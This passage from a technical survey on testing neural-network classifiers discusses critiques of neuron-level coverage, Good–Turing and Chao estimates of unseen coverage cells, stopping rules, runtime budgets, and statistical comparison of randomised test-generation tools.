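In the worked example with outputs (1, 9), (3, 9) and (12, 5), the variances are 22.9 and 3.6, and the covariance is −8.9. The covariance appears twice in the table, so the score is (22.9 + 3.6 + 2 × 8.9)/4, or about 11.1. This score doesn't require choosing a threshold or a number of sections.

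### The 2026 review

In their review of NLC for ICSE 2026, Kim and colleagues argue that it isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower the score. The earlier example with outputs of ±10 and ±5 showed this for one neuron, and it also happens with two. Adding a test with outputs (5, 7) to the worked example reaches two new sections and raises multisection coverage from 40% to 60%, but NLC falls from 11.1 to 8.3 because the new test is close to the average of the others.

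Yuan and colleagues avoid such falls by updating the score only when a test raises it, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured this effect by shuffling standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. Depending on the network, the lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A tester comparing two ImageNet suites whose scores differ by 5% couldn't be sure which was better.

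Yuan and colleagues had already addressed part of this objection in their original paper. According to Kim and colleagues, they argued that coverage of a network isn't directly comparable to coverage of ordinary software, and that developers should treat NLC as a quantity to maximise. This defence is reasonable if NLC only guides a test generator, but it doesn't help a developer decide when to stop testing.

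Kim and colleagues also question whether NLC captures correlations as intended. They give two covariance tables for three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In one table, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, only the first and third are correlated, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in each table add up to 16, so NLC is the same for both patterns.

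They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant, which is 56 for the first table and 48 for the second. The determinant measures the volume over which the outputs spread, but it takes longer to compute and can fall when tests are added. It also has a different form of geometric diversity's weakness, since it is always zero if a suite has no more tests than the layer has neurons. It is also zero if one neuron has the same output on every test.

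Another problem is that NLC adds up the layers' scores, so layers with large outputs can dominate the total. Covariance grows with the square of the outputs, so a layer whose outputs are ten times as large can contribute a hundred times as much. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89% of NLC in every network they tested. They acknowledge that the last layer may be the most meaningful to test, since deeper layers represent more abstract features. But Yuan and colleagues meant NLC to include information from all the layers. Reporting a score for each layer would preserve that information, although one test suite could then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others.

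### Ranking suites by assumed diversity

Kim and colleagues' other main objection concerns the experiments that supported NLC. Yuan and colleagues ranked test suites by how diverse they assumed each one was, and expected a good criterion to score them in the same order. They ranked a suite of 10,000 ordinary test images highest. Two other suites contained copies of just 100 images with random noise added, and they ranked the suite with 100,000 copies above the one with 10,000.

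Kim and colleagues reply that diversity depends on how it is measured, because noisy copies that look alike to people can produce different responses in a network. As a counterexample, they sorted CIFAR-10 test images into 100 clusters by neuron activity and took one image from each. They then compared histograms of neuron activity for noisy copies of these 100 images with histograms for the full test set. The difference was less than a hundredth of the difference they found when all 100 images came from a single cluster.

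The experiment shows that the choice of the 100 images matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that the copies are as diverse as the full set, because two suites can have similar average activity even if one contains far fewer kinds of image. For most purposes, it still seems sensible to assume that 10,000 different photographs are more varied than 100 photographs with noise, but that assumption isn't enough to determine which criterion is best.

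Yuan and colleagues also assumed that 10,000 ordinary images should score higher than 1,000 images that an attack had altered without changing the classifier's prediction. Kim and colleagues think such alterations can be useful because they move images closer to the decision boundary. They made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier, and altered images exposed 46 of them while ordinary images exposed 44. The difference is small, but it contradicts the idea that altered images must be weaker tests.

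Kim and colleagues recommend comparing criteria on nested suites, in which each suite contains all the tests of the one before it. The larger suite is then at least as thorough under any definition of diversity, and a tester can measure how strongly each criterion responds to the added tests. This comparison is fairer, but a criterion can pass it easily, since even a count of the tests would rise with each larger suite.

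## How much has the search not yet seen, and when can it stop?

A search usually fills new cells quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A flat coverage curve may mean that nothing is left to find, that the search is stuck in one part of the input space, or that the metric has reached its maximum. For example, every set of 800 digit images that Usman and colleagues assembled had 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, so no further image could raise the score.

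A curve can also look flat while it is still rising. Suppose a search finds 50 new cells each time the number of tests grows tenfold. It finds 50 between 1,000 and 10,000 tests, but only about two between 10,000 and 11,000. A tester who stops there will miss about 48 cells that the search would have found by 100,000 tests.

This kind of growth is common in fuzzing, which tests ordinary software on huge numbers of randomly varied inputs. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) examined week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs. When coverage was plotted against the logarithm of time, the curve levelled off for only one program.

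The time since the last discovery is also a poor guide. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library and counted the paths that its inputs took through the code. The most recent new path was 18 minutes old after 12 hours of testing but only 31 seconds old after 24 hours, even though Böhme estimated that new paths had become about nine times rarer.

### Counting what turned up only once

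Böhme borrows a better method from ecologists, who estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. Each test corresponds to a caught animal, and each cell, path or other behaviour corresponds to a species. Species caught only once suggest that the sample missed others like them, so they are more useful for estimating what is missing than species caught hundreds of times.

If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test finds a new one is about

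P(new) ≈ f₁ / n.

This is the Good–Turing estimator, which grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. If each test hits a given cell with probability p, the chance that exactly one of n tests hits it is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that the first n − 1 tests miss it and the last one hits it is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1/n as large. Summed over all cells, the expected value of f₁/n is therefore exactly the chance that the last test finds a new cell, however common or rare the cells are.

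The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives the total number of species, including the unseen ones:

total ≈ S + f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice.

Suppose 10,000 tests (n) fill 412 cells of a feature map, and 37 of those cells contain exactly one test (f₁) and 12 contain exactly two (f₂). The estimated chance that the next test fills a new cell is f₁/n = 37/10,000, or 0.37%, so we expect one new cell in about 270 tests. A common approximation for the standard error, √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, gives 0.08 percentage points. Chao's formula gives an estimate of f₁²/(2f₂) = 37²/24, or about 57 unseen cells, for a total of about 469.

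The search has therefore filled about 88% of the cells it could reach, yet 99.6% of its tests now land in cells it has already filled. The figures differ because only about one test in 15,000 would land in any given missing cell. Chao's estimate counts all cells equally, while f₁/n weights each cell by how often the generator produces it.

Böhme also gives a formula for what m more tests would find:

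new cells ≈ U · [1 − (1 − f₁/(nU + f₁))ᵐ],

where U is the estimated number of unseen cells. Another 10,000 tests should fill about 27 of the 57, after which the chance of finding a new cell with each test would be about 0.19%.

Chao's formula estimates a lower bound on the total. It is accurate when the rarest species are about equally common. If the map had another thousand cells, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being reached by any given test, 10,000 tests would almost certainly reach none of them.

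### What an adaptive search does to the estimates

Both formulas assume that tests are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The distribution may strongly favour some cells, but earlier results must not affect later tests. Search-based tools violate this assumption by design.

Suppose a search of the two-input classifier gets stuck on the right of the 24-cell grid and keeps hitting the same five cells. No cell has exactly one test, so f₁ is 0. The formulas then give a zero chance of reaching a new cell and an estimated total of five cells. But a random point in the box would land in an unfilled cell 79% of the time.

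A tool that aims for unfilled cells causes the opposite error. If it puts exactly one test in each of the 24 cells, f₁/n is 100%, although no cells are left to find. Chao's estimator replaces f₁²/(2f₂) with f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 when f₂ is 0, so it estimates nearly 300 cells for a 24-cell grid. The archive of a tool like DeepHyperion creates the same problem because it keeps only one input per cell. Testers who use these formulas need to record the cell of every generated input, including those the tool discards.

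AFL is adaptive too, since it keeps inputs that find new paths and varies them. In Böhme's run on the image library, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 just before six hours, then rose sharply. After a week, AFL had found 5,392. Böhme found that the bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer, because the search then changes less. He still recommends checking the estimators separately for each search-based technique.

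For a classifier, one way around the problem is to freeze the generator once the search finishes. The tester fixes the starting inputs and the rules for changing them, draws new tests at random, and applies the formulas only to those tests. The estimates then describe what the frozen generator can produce, which may be less than another tool could reach.

### How large are the errors?

Böhme's evaluation was encouraging, but it compared the estimates with what the fuzzer had found after 100 hours. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators, including a version of Chao's, on five tiny programs for which they could establish the true number of species. The jackknife, which adds f₁ to the number of species seen, was one of the simplest and among the best.

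On six real programs, all seven estimators predicted what Liyanage and colleagues call false peaks. After a day of testing the video software FFmpeg, for example, the fuzzer had covered 15,296 blocks of code, and the estimates of the total ranged from 15,362 to 17,237. By the end of the week, it had covered 22,555, more than any of the estimates.

Adaptive search only partly explains why early estimates are poor. Liyanage and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated, independent draws from a fixed distribution, where the true total was known. The estimates were still of little use until the run reached about a tenth of the length needed to find everything. After that, they came within 3% of the total.

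Other studies estimate residual risk, the probability that the next test reveals a fault nobody has found. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, ESEC/FSE 2021) covers greybox fuzzers, tools like AFL that build on inputs that raise coverage. Lee and Böhme explain in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025) that f₁/n underestimates the chance of a discovery for these tools, and they describe two corrections from the 2021 work. The first counts only the species seen once since the fuzzer last added to its stored inputs. The second makes a separate estimate for each stored input and averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that input. The second worked best, while the first sometimes still gave estimates that were too low.

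When tests are independent and each can cover many species, as one image activates many neurons, f₁/n is often too high. In an example from Lee and Böhme, the 100th test enters a long, unexplored part of a program and raises f₁ from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one species seen only once. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 0.03.

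Lee and Böhme compared the two methods on eight programs, with the fuzzer's adaptive features switched off. The table shows when each method would have stopped the run for a given target probability of discovery.

| Program | Target | Target actually reached | Stop using f₁/n | Stop using the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6.4 min | 355.9 min | 7.2 min |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 92.6 min | 354.6 min | 92.2 min |
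| libpng | 1 in 10 million | 291.7 min | 565.1 min | 539.3 min |
| libpcap | 1 in 100 million | 1.6 min | 780.7 min | 567.2 min |

Excluding libpcap, where both methods did badly, the median error in the stopping time was 17% with the new estimate and 127% with f₁/n. The new estimate is clearly better, but it is much less reliable when discoveries are extremely rare.

Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (*Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, 2024) forecast how quickly an adaptive fuzzer will find new code if it keeps running. They shuffle the tests within stretches of the run so that the tests resemble draws from one distribution, then estimate the discovery rate and extrapolate its trend. On four of five programs, their forecast error was at least ten times smaller than that of an existing method from ecology.

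None of these studies tested a classifier, and published applications to classifiers are hard to find. The measured errors may not carry over to classifiers, partly because fuzzers often run millions of tests, while Weissl and colleagues allowed only 15,000 runs of the classifier for each boundary input. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which applies f₁/n to a method for grouping data, cautions that a rule based on this estimate alone can stop too early when the sample is small. For example, if the first three tests all land in the same cell, f₁/n is already 0.

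### Weighting cells by expected use

Coverage usually gives every cell the same weight, although some kinds of input are far more common in practice. An operational profile assigns each cell i the probability wᵢ that an input in actual use will fall there. Weighted coverage is the sum of these probabilities over the filled cells:

weighted coverage = Σ_{filled cells} wᵢ.

Suppose 90% of the inputs that people give the two-input classifier have y below 10. A suite that fills the 12 cells in the lower half of the grid and a suite that fills the 12 in the upper half both have ordinary coverage of 50%, but the first has weighted coverage of 90% and the second has 10%.

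Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, use the profile to estimate how often a classifier will be wrong. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robustly the classifier gives the right answer in each, and combine the results according to expected use. In simplified form, the probability of misclassification per input is

pmi = Σ wᵢ · eᵢ,

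where eᵢ is the share of inputs in cell i that the classifier gets wrong. If the two-input classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs in the lower half and 5% in the upper half, the result is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%. Weighting the halves equally would give 2.55%.

The weighted figure is more relevant to everyday reliability, but it depends on an accurate profile. If people's habits change and half the inputs come from the upper half, the error rate rises to 2.55% even though the classifier hasn't changed. The profile also ignores how serious a mistake is. A driving system may rarely encounter a child running into the road, but a tester would still want that cell filled. Zhao and colleagues attach confidence levels to their estimates, though they demonstrated the method only on simplified case studies.

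The discovery estimate can use the same weights. If the tests are random draws from the operational profile, f₁/n estimates the chance that the next input in actual use will fall in an untested cell. Böhme notes that his framework allows this, as long as the sampling doesn't adapt during the run.

### Choosing a stopping rule

| Stop when | What the rule promises | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
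| Coverage reaches a preset target | The suite has exercised that share of the listed items | A known maximum, which NLC lacks |
| f₁/n falls below a chosen level | The next test from this generator is unlikely to fill a new cell | Independent draws and a large sample |
| A test costs more than its expected discoveries are worth | More tests from this generator won't pay off on average | The same, plus a value for each discovery |
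| n fresh inputs from actual use produce no failures | The failure rate in use is below 3/n with 95% confidence | Correct labels and a stable operational profile |

A long period without discoveries is weak evidence that little remains to be found. The fuzzer AFL has an option to stop when a complete pass through its stored inputs finds no new path, starting with the 100th pass. Böhme found that this rule would have stopped the test of OpenSSL, an encryption library, after about six hours, but the fuzzer found over 300 more paths by 48 hours.

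An estimate of the total number of cells is more useful as a reason to continue than as a reason to stop, because the true total is often higher than the estimate. If a run has covered only 60% of the estimated total, there is probably a lot left to find. Böhme suggests treating a run as incomplete below 95% and nearly complete from 98%. After a day on FFmpeg, a run had reached 99.6% of the jackknife estimate, but the fuzzer covered over 7,000 more blocks that week.

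The f₁/n rule concerns new cells, but a cell the search has already filled can still contain a fault. Böhme argues that the estimate also bounds the chance of a new failure if the tests have produced none, but relying on this is risky when cells are large. After 3,000 random tests of the two-input classifier, each of the 24 cells contains about 125 tests, so f₁ is almost certainly 0, and so is the estimate. Those tests still have a 68% chance of missing a faulty disc of radius 0.1. Lee and Böhme set f₁ to 1 whenever it falls to 0, which gives an estimate of 0.033% here. That is above the disc's 0.013% share of the box, but unlike the rule of three, it doesn't come with a confidence level.

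The cost rule makes sense when each test is slow or expensive. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) describes one such rule, which compares the expected gain from new discoveries with the cost of another sample. If a simulated drive costs $1 and filling a new cell is worth $100, the search should stop when the chance of a discovery falls below 1%. At a 0.37% chance, each drive would return 37 cents on average.

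Only the rule based on fresh inputs from actual use directly bounds how often the classifier will fail in practice. If the classifier fails on one of those inputs and the developers retrain it to fix the failure, they need a new sample, because the classifier may now get the old inputs right without having improved on others.

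## How should runtime be counted and weighed against exploration?

To stop a search when another test is no longer worth the time, a tester has to know how long a test takes. A tool's runtime has several parts, and some grow much faster than others.

### Four costs in one number

For a search that calls the classifier n times, the total runtime is

T = P + n·c + S(n) + M(n).

Here P is the time spent on one-off preparation, such as training an image generator, and c is the time per classifier call. S(n) is the time spent on the search itself, such as choosing which inputs to vary, and M(n) is the time spent computing the measure of exploration.

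In adaptive random testing, S(n), the time spent choosing tests, can exceed the time spent running them. To choose each new test, the method draws several random candidates and keeps the one whose nearest existing test is farthest away. With ten candidates per test, a suite of 10,000 tests needs about 500 million distance calculations, which take 500 seconds at one microsecond each. Calling the classifier 10,000 times adds only 10 seconds if each call takes a millisecond, but about a week if each call is a one-minute simulated drive.

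In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 deliberately altered programs and found the method highly inefficient once they counted its distance calculations. Many earlier papers had described it as better than plain random testing because it needs fewer tests to find a failure. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. The result might not hold for a classifier that takes seconds per call. *Toward Cost-Effective Adaptive Random Testing*, presented in 2025, proposes using approximate nearest neighbours to reduce the overhead.

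Preparation time matters less the more often the tester reuses the result. If training a generator takes 10 hours and saves 30 minutes per testing session, the tester recovers the training time after 20 sessions. A comparison that leaves out the 10 hours would mislead someone who needs only one session.

Time spent computing a measure counts against a tool only if the tool's search uses that measure. Tools guided by neuron coverage, for example, spend most of their running time calculating it, and anyone who runs them has to wait for that. If an evaluator fills in a feature map after the search has finished, that time counts as part of the evaluation.

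### Equal time, equal calls or equal tests

A fair comparison gives every tool the same budget, but the choice of budget can affect which tool ranks first. The three tools in this table are invented, and each fills new cells of a feature map at a constant rate.

| Tool | Calls per new cell | Tests returned per new cell | Time per call, including the search | Time per new cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
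| Random sampler | 100 | 100 | 1 ms | 0.1 s |
| Distance-based search | 50 | 50 | 10 ms | 0.5 s |
| Selective search | 200 | 2 | 1 ms | 0.2 s |

The random sampler ranks first when all three methods get equal time, the distance-based search when they make equal numbers of classifier calls, and the selective search when they return equal numbers of tests. If each classifier call took a second instead of a millisecond, the distance-based search would also rank first on time, at about 50 seconds per cell compared with 100 for the random sampler.

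Equal time is the right budget for a tester with a deadline who is choosing between two finished tools, provided both run on the same machine. Time is less reliable for comparing search methods because it also depends on the programming language, coding style and hardware. For this reason, *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which presents a platform for comparing optimisation algorithms, counts calls to the function being optimised. It adds that the results can usually be adjusted afterwards if an algorithm's own computation takes up most of the time. *IOHprofiler* (2018), which presents a similar platform, warns that the number of calls reflects computing time only when the calls take up most of it.

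Comparing methods on equal numbers of tests makes sense when people have to label or inspect every test, since their time may cost far more than the computer's. But this comparison leaves out the work spent on discarded tests. The selective search makes 100 calls for each test it returns. If an evaluator records the time, the number of calls and the number of returned tests each time a search reaches a new cell, readers can compare methods under whichever budget suits them.

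### Why one time limit is not enough

In another invented example, tool A fills 40 cells in 10 minutes and then stalls. Tool B has filled 25 cells by 10 minutes and 60 cells by 60 minutes. The table is calculated as if B fills cells at a steady rate between those times.

| Question | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cells after 10 minutes | 40 | 25 |
| Cells after 60 minutes | 40 | 60 |
| Time to fill 40 cells | 10 min | 31 min |
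| Time to fill 50 cells | Never | 46 min |

A study would find A better with a 10-minute limit and B better with an hour's limit. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) notes that the best algorithm can change with the time budget or the target, and describes comparing algorithms by their entire curve of quality over time instead.

Hansen and colleagues prefer measuring the time taken to reach a fixed target over measuring what is achieved within a fixed budget. It is clear what "A reaches 40 cells three times as fast as B" means, but we can't tell from "B fills 50% more cells than A" how much harder the extra cells were to fill. Pei and colleagues measure against a fixed target when they report how long DeepXplore takes to reach full neuron coverage. The drawback is that some runs never reach the target.

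Hansen and colleagues handle those runs by imagining that the tester restarts the tool until it succeeds. If a share p of the runs reach the target, the expected time is

E = (mean time of successful runs) + ((1 − p)/p) × (mean time of failed runs).

Suppose two of five runs reach 50 cells, taking 20 minutes on average, and the other three stop after an hour without reaching 50. The expected time to reach 50 cells is 20 + 1.5 × 60 = 110 minutes. If both successful runs finished within half an hour, stopping every run at 30 minutes would reduce this to 65. The result depends heavily on the time limit. It also overestimates the time needed for feature maps, because a tester can keep the cells that failed runs filled and add to them.

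### When one tool dominates another

One tool dominates another if it has filled at least as many cells at every point in time and more at some point. A tester who cares only about time and filled cells has no reason to choose the dominated tool. In the example, neither tool dominates, because their curves cross at about 31 minutes.

The same idea works for single results. A result of 40 cells in 10 minutes dominates 25 cells in 10 minutes, but not 60 cells in an hour. The choice between 40 cells in 10 minutes and 60 in an hour depends on what the tester's time is worth.

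A single weighted score makes that choice without showing it. For example, the score could be

score = cells − λ × minutes,

where λ is the number of cells that the evaluator considers a minute to be worth. A's result after 10 minutes scores 40 − 10λ, and B's after an hour scores 60 − 60λ. B wins if λ is below 0.4 and A wins if it is above. Nothing in the data determines λ, so a report that gives only the scores has in effect chosen the winner for the reader.

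Dividing cells by minutes rewards stopping early, though it seems to avoid the need for a weight. A tool that filled 5 cells in the first minute and then crashed would score 5, compared with 4 for A and 1 for B.

Testers can also combine tools. In an hour, they could run A for 10 minutes and B for 50, and B would fill about 53 cells. If A filled at least 8 cells that B missed, the two together would fill more than the 60 cells B fills alone in an hour.

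### Coverage and time for text inputs

Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, measured both coverage and time for ten ways of generating arithmetic expressions such as "42+(-7*910)". Their two features were the length of the string and the number of digits in it. The tester chooses a preferred range for each feature, and these ranges form a box called the preference hypercube. Feature Space Hypercube Coverage is

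FSHC = (feature combinations covered in the box) / (all feature combinations in the box).

This metric is the share of filled cells in a feature map whose edges the tester fixes in advance. Fixing the edges prevents an extreme input from stretching the axes, which can happen when the edges depend on the inputs the tools produce.

Feldt and Poulding chose lengths from 3 to 50 and digit counts from 2 to 25, which gives 48 × 24 = 1,152 combinations. Every expression contains at least one operator, so it must have fewer digits than characters. This rule alone makes 276 combinations impossible, so coverage can't exceed 76%. The best search, an especially long run, reached 651 combinations, or 56.5%. Feldt and Poulding suggest dividing coverage by the best result seen, which would turn 52.7% into 93%, but the adjusted score changes whenever someone finds a better result.

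All ten methods use a generator that builds an expression through random choices, such as whether to insert a number or a bracketed expression. Parameters set the probabilities of these choices. The default model has 8 parameters, and a more detailed one has 16 because its probability of nesting depends on the current depth.

- Hill climbing makes small changes to the parameters and keeps a change if the new strings fall in less crowded cells.
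- Random resampling draws new parameters repeatedly. Two versions keep them for up to 5 or 10 strings, and spread the draws evenly over 10 or 30 bins per parameter.
- Nested Monte Carlo search tries 2 or 4 options at each choice, completes a string for each and takes the option with the best outcome. It updates its record of crowded cells either immediately or in batches.
- The simplest method draws the parameters once and never changes them.

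The table gives averages over 25 runs, except for the fifth row, which has 10.

| Method | Model | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill climbing | Detailed | 52.7% | 236 s |
| Resampling, up to 5 strings | Detailed | 52.5% | 519 s |
| Resampling, up to 10 strings | Detailed | 52.3% | 349 s |
| Resampling after every string | Detailed | 52.2% | 980 s |
| Resampling after every string | Default | 49.1% | 2,237 s |
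| Monte Carlo, 4 options, immediate | Default | 46.4% | 218 s |
| Monte Carlo, 2 options, immediate | Default | 45.4% | 231 s |
| Monte Carlo, 2 options, batches | Default | 45.2% | 234 s |
| Monte Carlo, 4 options, batches | Default | 44.7% | 229 s |
| Parameters drawn once | Default | 39.6% | 265 s |

Apart from hill climbing, the fast methods covered less. On these averages, hill climbing and the fastest Monte Carlo search are the only methods that no other method matches or beats on both runtime and coverage. The Monte Carlo search is 18 seconds faster but covers 6.3 percentage points less, so most testers would choose hill climbing.

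Random resampling came very close to hill climbing on coverage. Hill climbing's lead of 0.2 points over the next method is small compared with its standard deviation of 1.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that it covers more. Hill climbing's advantage is speed. Feldt and Poulding also note that random methods are less biased, which matters if a directed search steers away from the inputs that reveal a fault.

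Part of the difference between fast and slow methods comes from the choice of model, because every Monte Carlo search used the weaker default model. With resampling after every string, switching from the default to the detailed model raised coverage from 49.1% to 52.2% and cut the time by more than half.

Much of the runtime went to strings that the tester could never use, because some parameter settings produce such deep nesting that the string outgrows the computer's memory. Drawing new parameters as soon as this happened, and otherwise keeping them for up to 10 strings, took 349 seconds, compared with 980 seconds for drawing new ones after every string. A count of classifier calls would leave out the time spent on these unusable strings.

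The experiment also didn't run any software on the strings. Each run that Feldt and Poulding plot sampled 10,000 strings, so if testing a string took a tenth of a second, each method would take 1,000 seconds longer. The 349-second method would then take only 9% longer than hill climbing, instead of 48%.

Feldt and Poulding recommend that testers who explore the same features repeatedly build a statistical model in advance to predict which parameters produce which features. They didn't measure how long building the model would take or how much time it would save.

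### The cost of finding class borders

Zhu and Bayley (2021), in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, measured cost in both calls and seconds. They looked for border pairs, meaning two inputs that lie very close together but receive different classes. (They call a set of these pairs a Pareto front, a term that usually means a set of undominated options.) They compared three strategies:

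- Random target picks two inputs at random and continues only if their classes differ.
- Directed walk starts from one input and repeats the same small change, such as raising one feature, until the class changes or it reaches a step limit.
- Random walk does the same but picks the feature and direction at random for each step.

Once a strategy has two inputs with different classes, it moves them closer together by testing midpoints, as EDGE does. For numerical features, each test halves the distance between them, so 20 tests reduce it by a factor of about a million. On the two-input classifier, where class 1 fills 80% of the box, a random pair has different classes 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

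Zhu and Bayley define capability as the share of attempts that find a pair, and cost as the average number of classifier calls per pair. On ten hand-written classifiers with two inputs, the random target strategy needed 10.8 calls per pair on average, random walk 33.4 and directed walk 158.3. They caution that these classifiers may not represent real ones well enough to rank the strategies.

They then trained 48 models, 16 on each of three datasets. The wine data has 11 continuous features, the mushroom data has 22 categorical ones, and the bank data has both. The table gives average calls per pair, followed by average capability.

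| Strategy | Wine quality | Mushroom edibility | Bank customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed walk | 25.7 calls, 36% | 25.6 calls, 4% | 19.3 calls, 26% |
| Random target | 17.4 calls, 44% | 6.2 calls, 25% | 14.1 calls, 26% |
| Random walk | 20.7 calls, 62% | 92.0 calls, 26% | 15.9 calls, 63% |

Random target needed the fewest calls on all three datasets, but random walk was more likely to find a pair in a given attempt. Directed walk rarely succeeded on mushrooms because it changes only one feature, and changing whether a mushroom counts as edible usually takes at least two. The average call counts exclude models on which a strategy found no pairs, since the number of calls needed would be infinite.

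To convert calls into time, Zhu and Bayley use

time = W × C × E × s,

where W is the number of attempts, C the capability, E the calls per pair and s the seconds per call. For example, 1,000 attempts with a capability of 40% and 11 calls per pair make 4,400 calls. That takes 4.4 seconds at a millisecond per call, or about three days at a minute per call. The formula leaves out the strategy's own computation.

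They also measured the speed directly, in border pairs per second, so higher numbers are better. These are the results for the wine data.

| Type of classifier | Directed walk | Random target | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 272.7 | 260.6 | 202.6 |
| Decision tree | 84.5 | 266.7 | 203.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 146.8 | 156.8 | 148.7 |
| Support vector machine | 37.0 | 68.9 | 52.7 |
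| Nearest neighbours | 30.2 | 22.0 | 37.7 |
| Hard voting (combines three models) | 21.7 | 32.1 | 28.6 |
| Soft voting (combines three models) | 8.6 | 20.3 | 14.4 |
| Stacking (feeds models' outputs to another model) | 9.0 | 13.2 | 10.9 |

The type of classifier usually affected runtime more than the strategy did. Generating each pair took about 20 times longer with stacking than with logistic regression, probably because each stacking prediction requires running several models.

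Zhu and Bayley conclude from the average speed that 1,000 pairs take less than 10 seconds, but averaging speeds understates the effect of slow classifiers on runtime. On the wine data, random target averages 105 pairs per second, which implies 9.5 seconds for 1,000 pairs. Calculating the time for each of the eight classifiers and then averaging gives 29 seconds.

On the bank data, random target needed fewer calls per pair than random walk (14.1 compared with 15.9), but random walk found more pairs per second (156 compared with 106). The two averages don't cover exactly the same models, so this is only moderate evidence that random target was slower in practice.

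### Searching for a border that isn't there

Two classifiers appeared to have no border. A naive Bayes model labelled every mushroom in its training data poisonous, and a support vector machine predicted that every bank customer would stay. The table gives the time for 1,000 attempts.

| Classifier | Directed walk | Random target | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, mushrooms | 14.8 s | 0.25 s | 2.9 s |
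| Support vector machine, bank | 102.5 s | 0.69 s | 7.5 s |

Random target stops as soon as its two inputs have the same class, while the walks continue to their step limit. A search that finds nothing can therefore take a long time, and calls per pair can't measure that time because there are no pairs to divide by.

The quick answer is also weaker. If 1,000 independent random pairs all have matching classes, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that a second class covers less than about 0.15% of the inputs the pairs came from, but it could still exist elsewhere. Zhu and Bayley report in their summary that both walking strategies found some border pairs on every mushroom model, with capabilities of at least 0.8% and 2.15%. This conflicts with their statement that the naive Bayes model has no border, and suggests it may have one away from the training data.

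### Repeated runs and the role of chance

Most search-based tools make random choices, so the result of a single run may be due to luck. *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reviewed 16 software engineering papers from 2009 that used randomised algorithms. About half relied on a single run for at least some results, only six had 30 runs or more, and none reported a standardised effect size, which measures how large a difference is on a common scale. *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* extended the review to 2010 and found much the same problem.

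Arcuri and Briand recommend running each tool 1,000 times, or explaining why that isn't possible. For hour-long searches, 1,000 runs would take six weeks on one machine, so researchers who test classifiers often have a good reason to do fewer. Zohdinasab and colleagues, for example, ran DeepHyperion 30 times.

To compare two tools, they recommend the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the runs together and checks whether one tool's runs tend to rank higher. It doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve, which they often don't. They pair it with an effect size called A₁₂, the probability that a run of the first tool beats a run of the second, with ties counting as half:

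A₁₂ = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n.

Here R₁ is the sum of the first tool's ranks, and m and n are the numbers of runs of the first and second tools.

Suppose five runs of tool A fill 37, 39, 40, 41 and 43 cells in 30 minutes, and five runs of tool B fill 31, 36, 38, 44 and 46. Counting from the lowest, A's runs rank 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, which sum to 29. A₁₂ is (29/5 − 3)/5 = 0.56, so A's run fills more cells in 56% of the possible pairings. The test's p-value is 0.84, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 84% of the time if the tools were equally good, so these runs don't show which tool is better.

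The standard deviations still differ, at 2.2 cells for A and 6.1 for B, so a tester with time for only one run takes a bigger risk with B. Arcuri and Briand advise reporting the mean, median, standard deviation, p-value and effect size.

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, even one that hardly matters. If each tool is run 1,000 times, an effect size (A₁₂) of 0.53 gives a p-value of about 0.02, although the worse tool would still win 47% of the time.

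A rank test can also disagree with the averages. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, a new method needs 15% fewer tests than random testing on average to find a failure, but the rank test favours random testing because it usually finishes sooner, though it occasionally takes very long. Arcuri and Briand prefer the rank test, but for a tester who runs the search hundreds of times, those long runs add to the total time, so the average matters too.

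When some runs hit the time limit without reaching the target, Arcuri and Briand compare the success rates with Fisher's exact test. If one tool succeeds in 24 of 30 runs and another in 15 of 30, the test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the success rates are similar, Arcuri and Briand suggest comparing the times of the successful runs.

They also insist on random search as a baseline, because a sophisticated search can look impressive on an easy problem. In a 2009 study of automatic bug fixing by Weimer and colleagues, the search started with 40 random candidates. For half of the programs, it needed no more than 41 evaluations on average to find a fix, so it had barely gone beyond those random candidates.

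## How do search-based tools compare on these measures?

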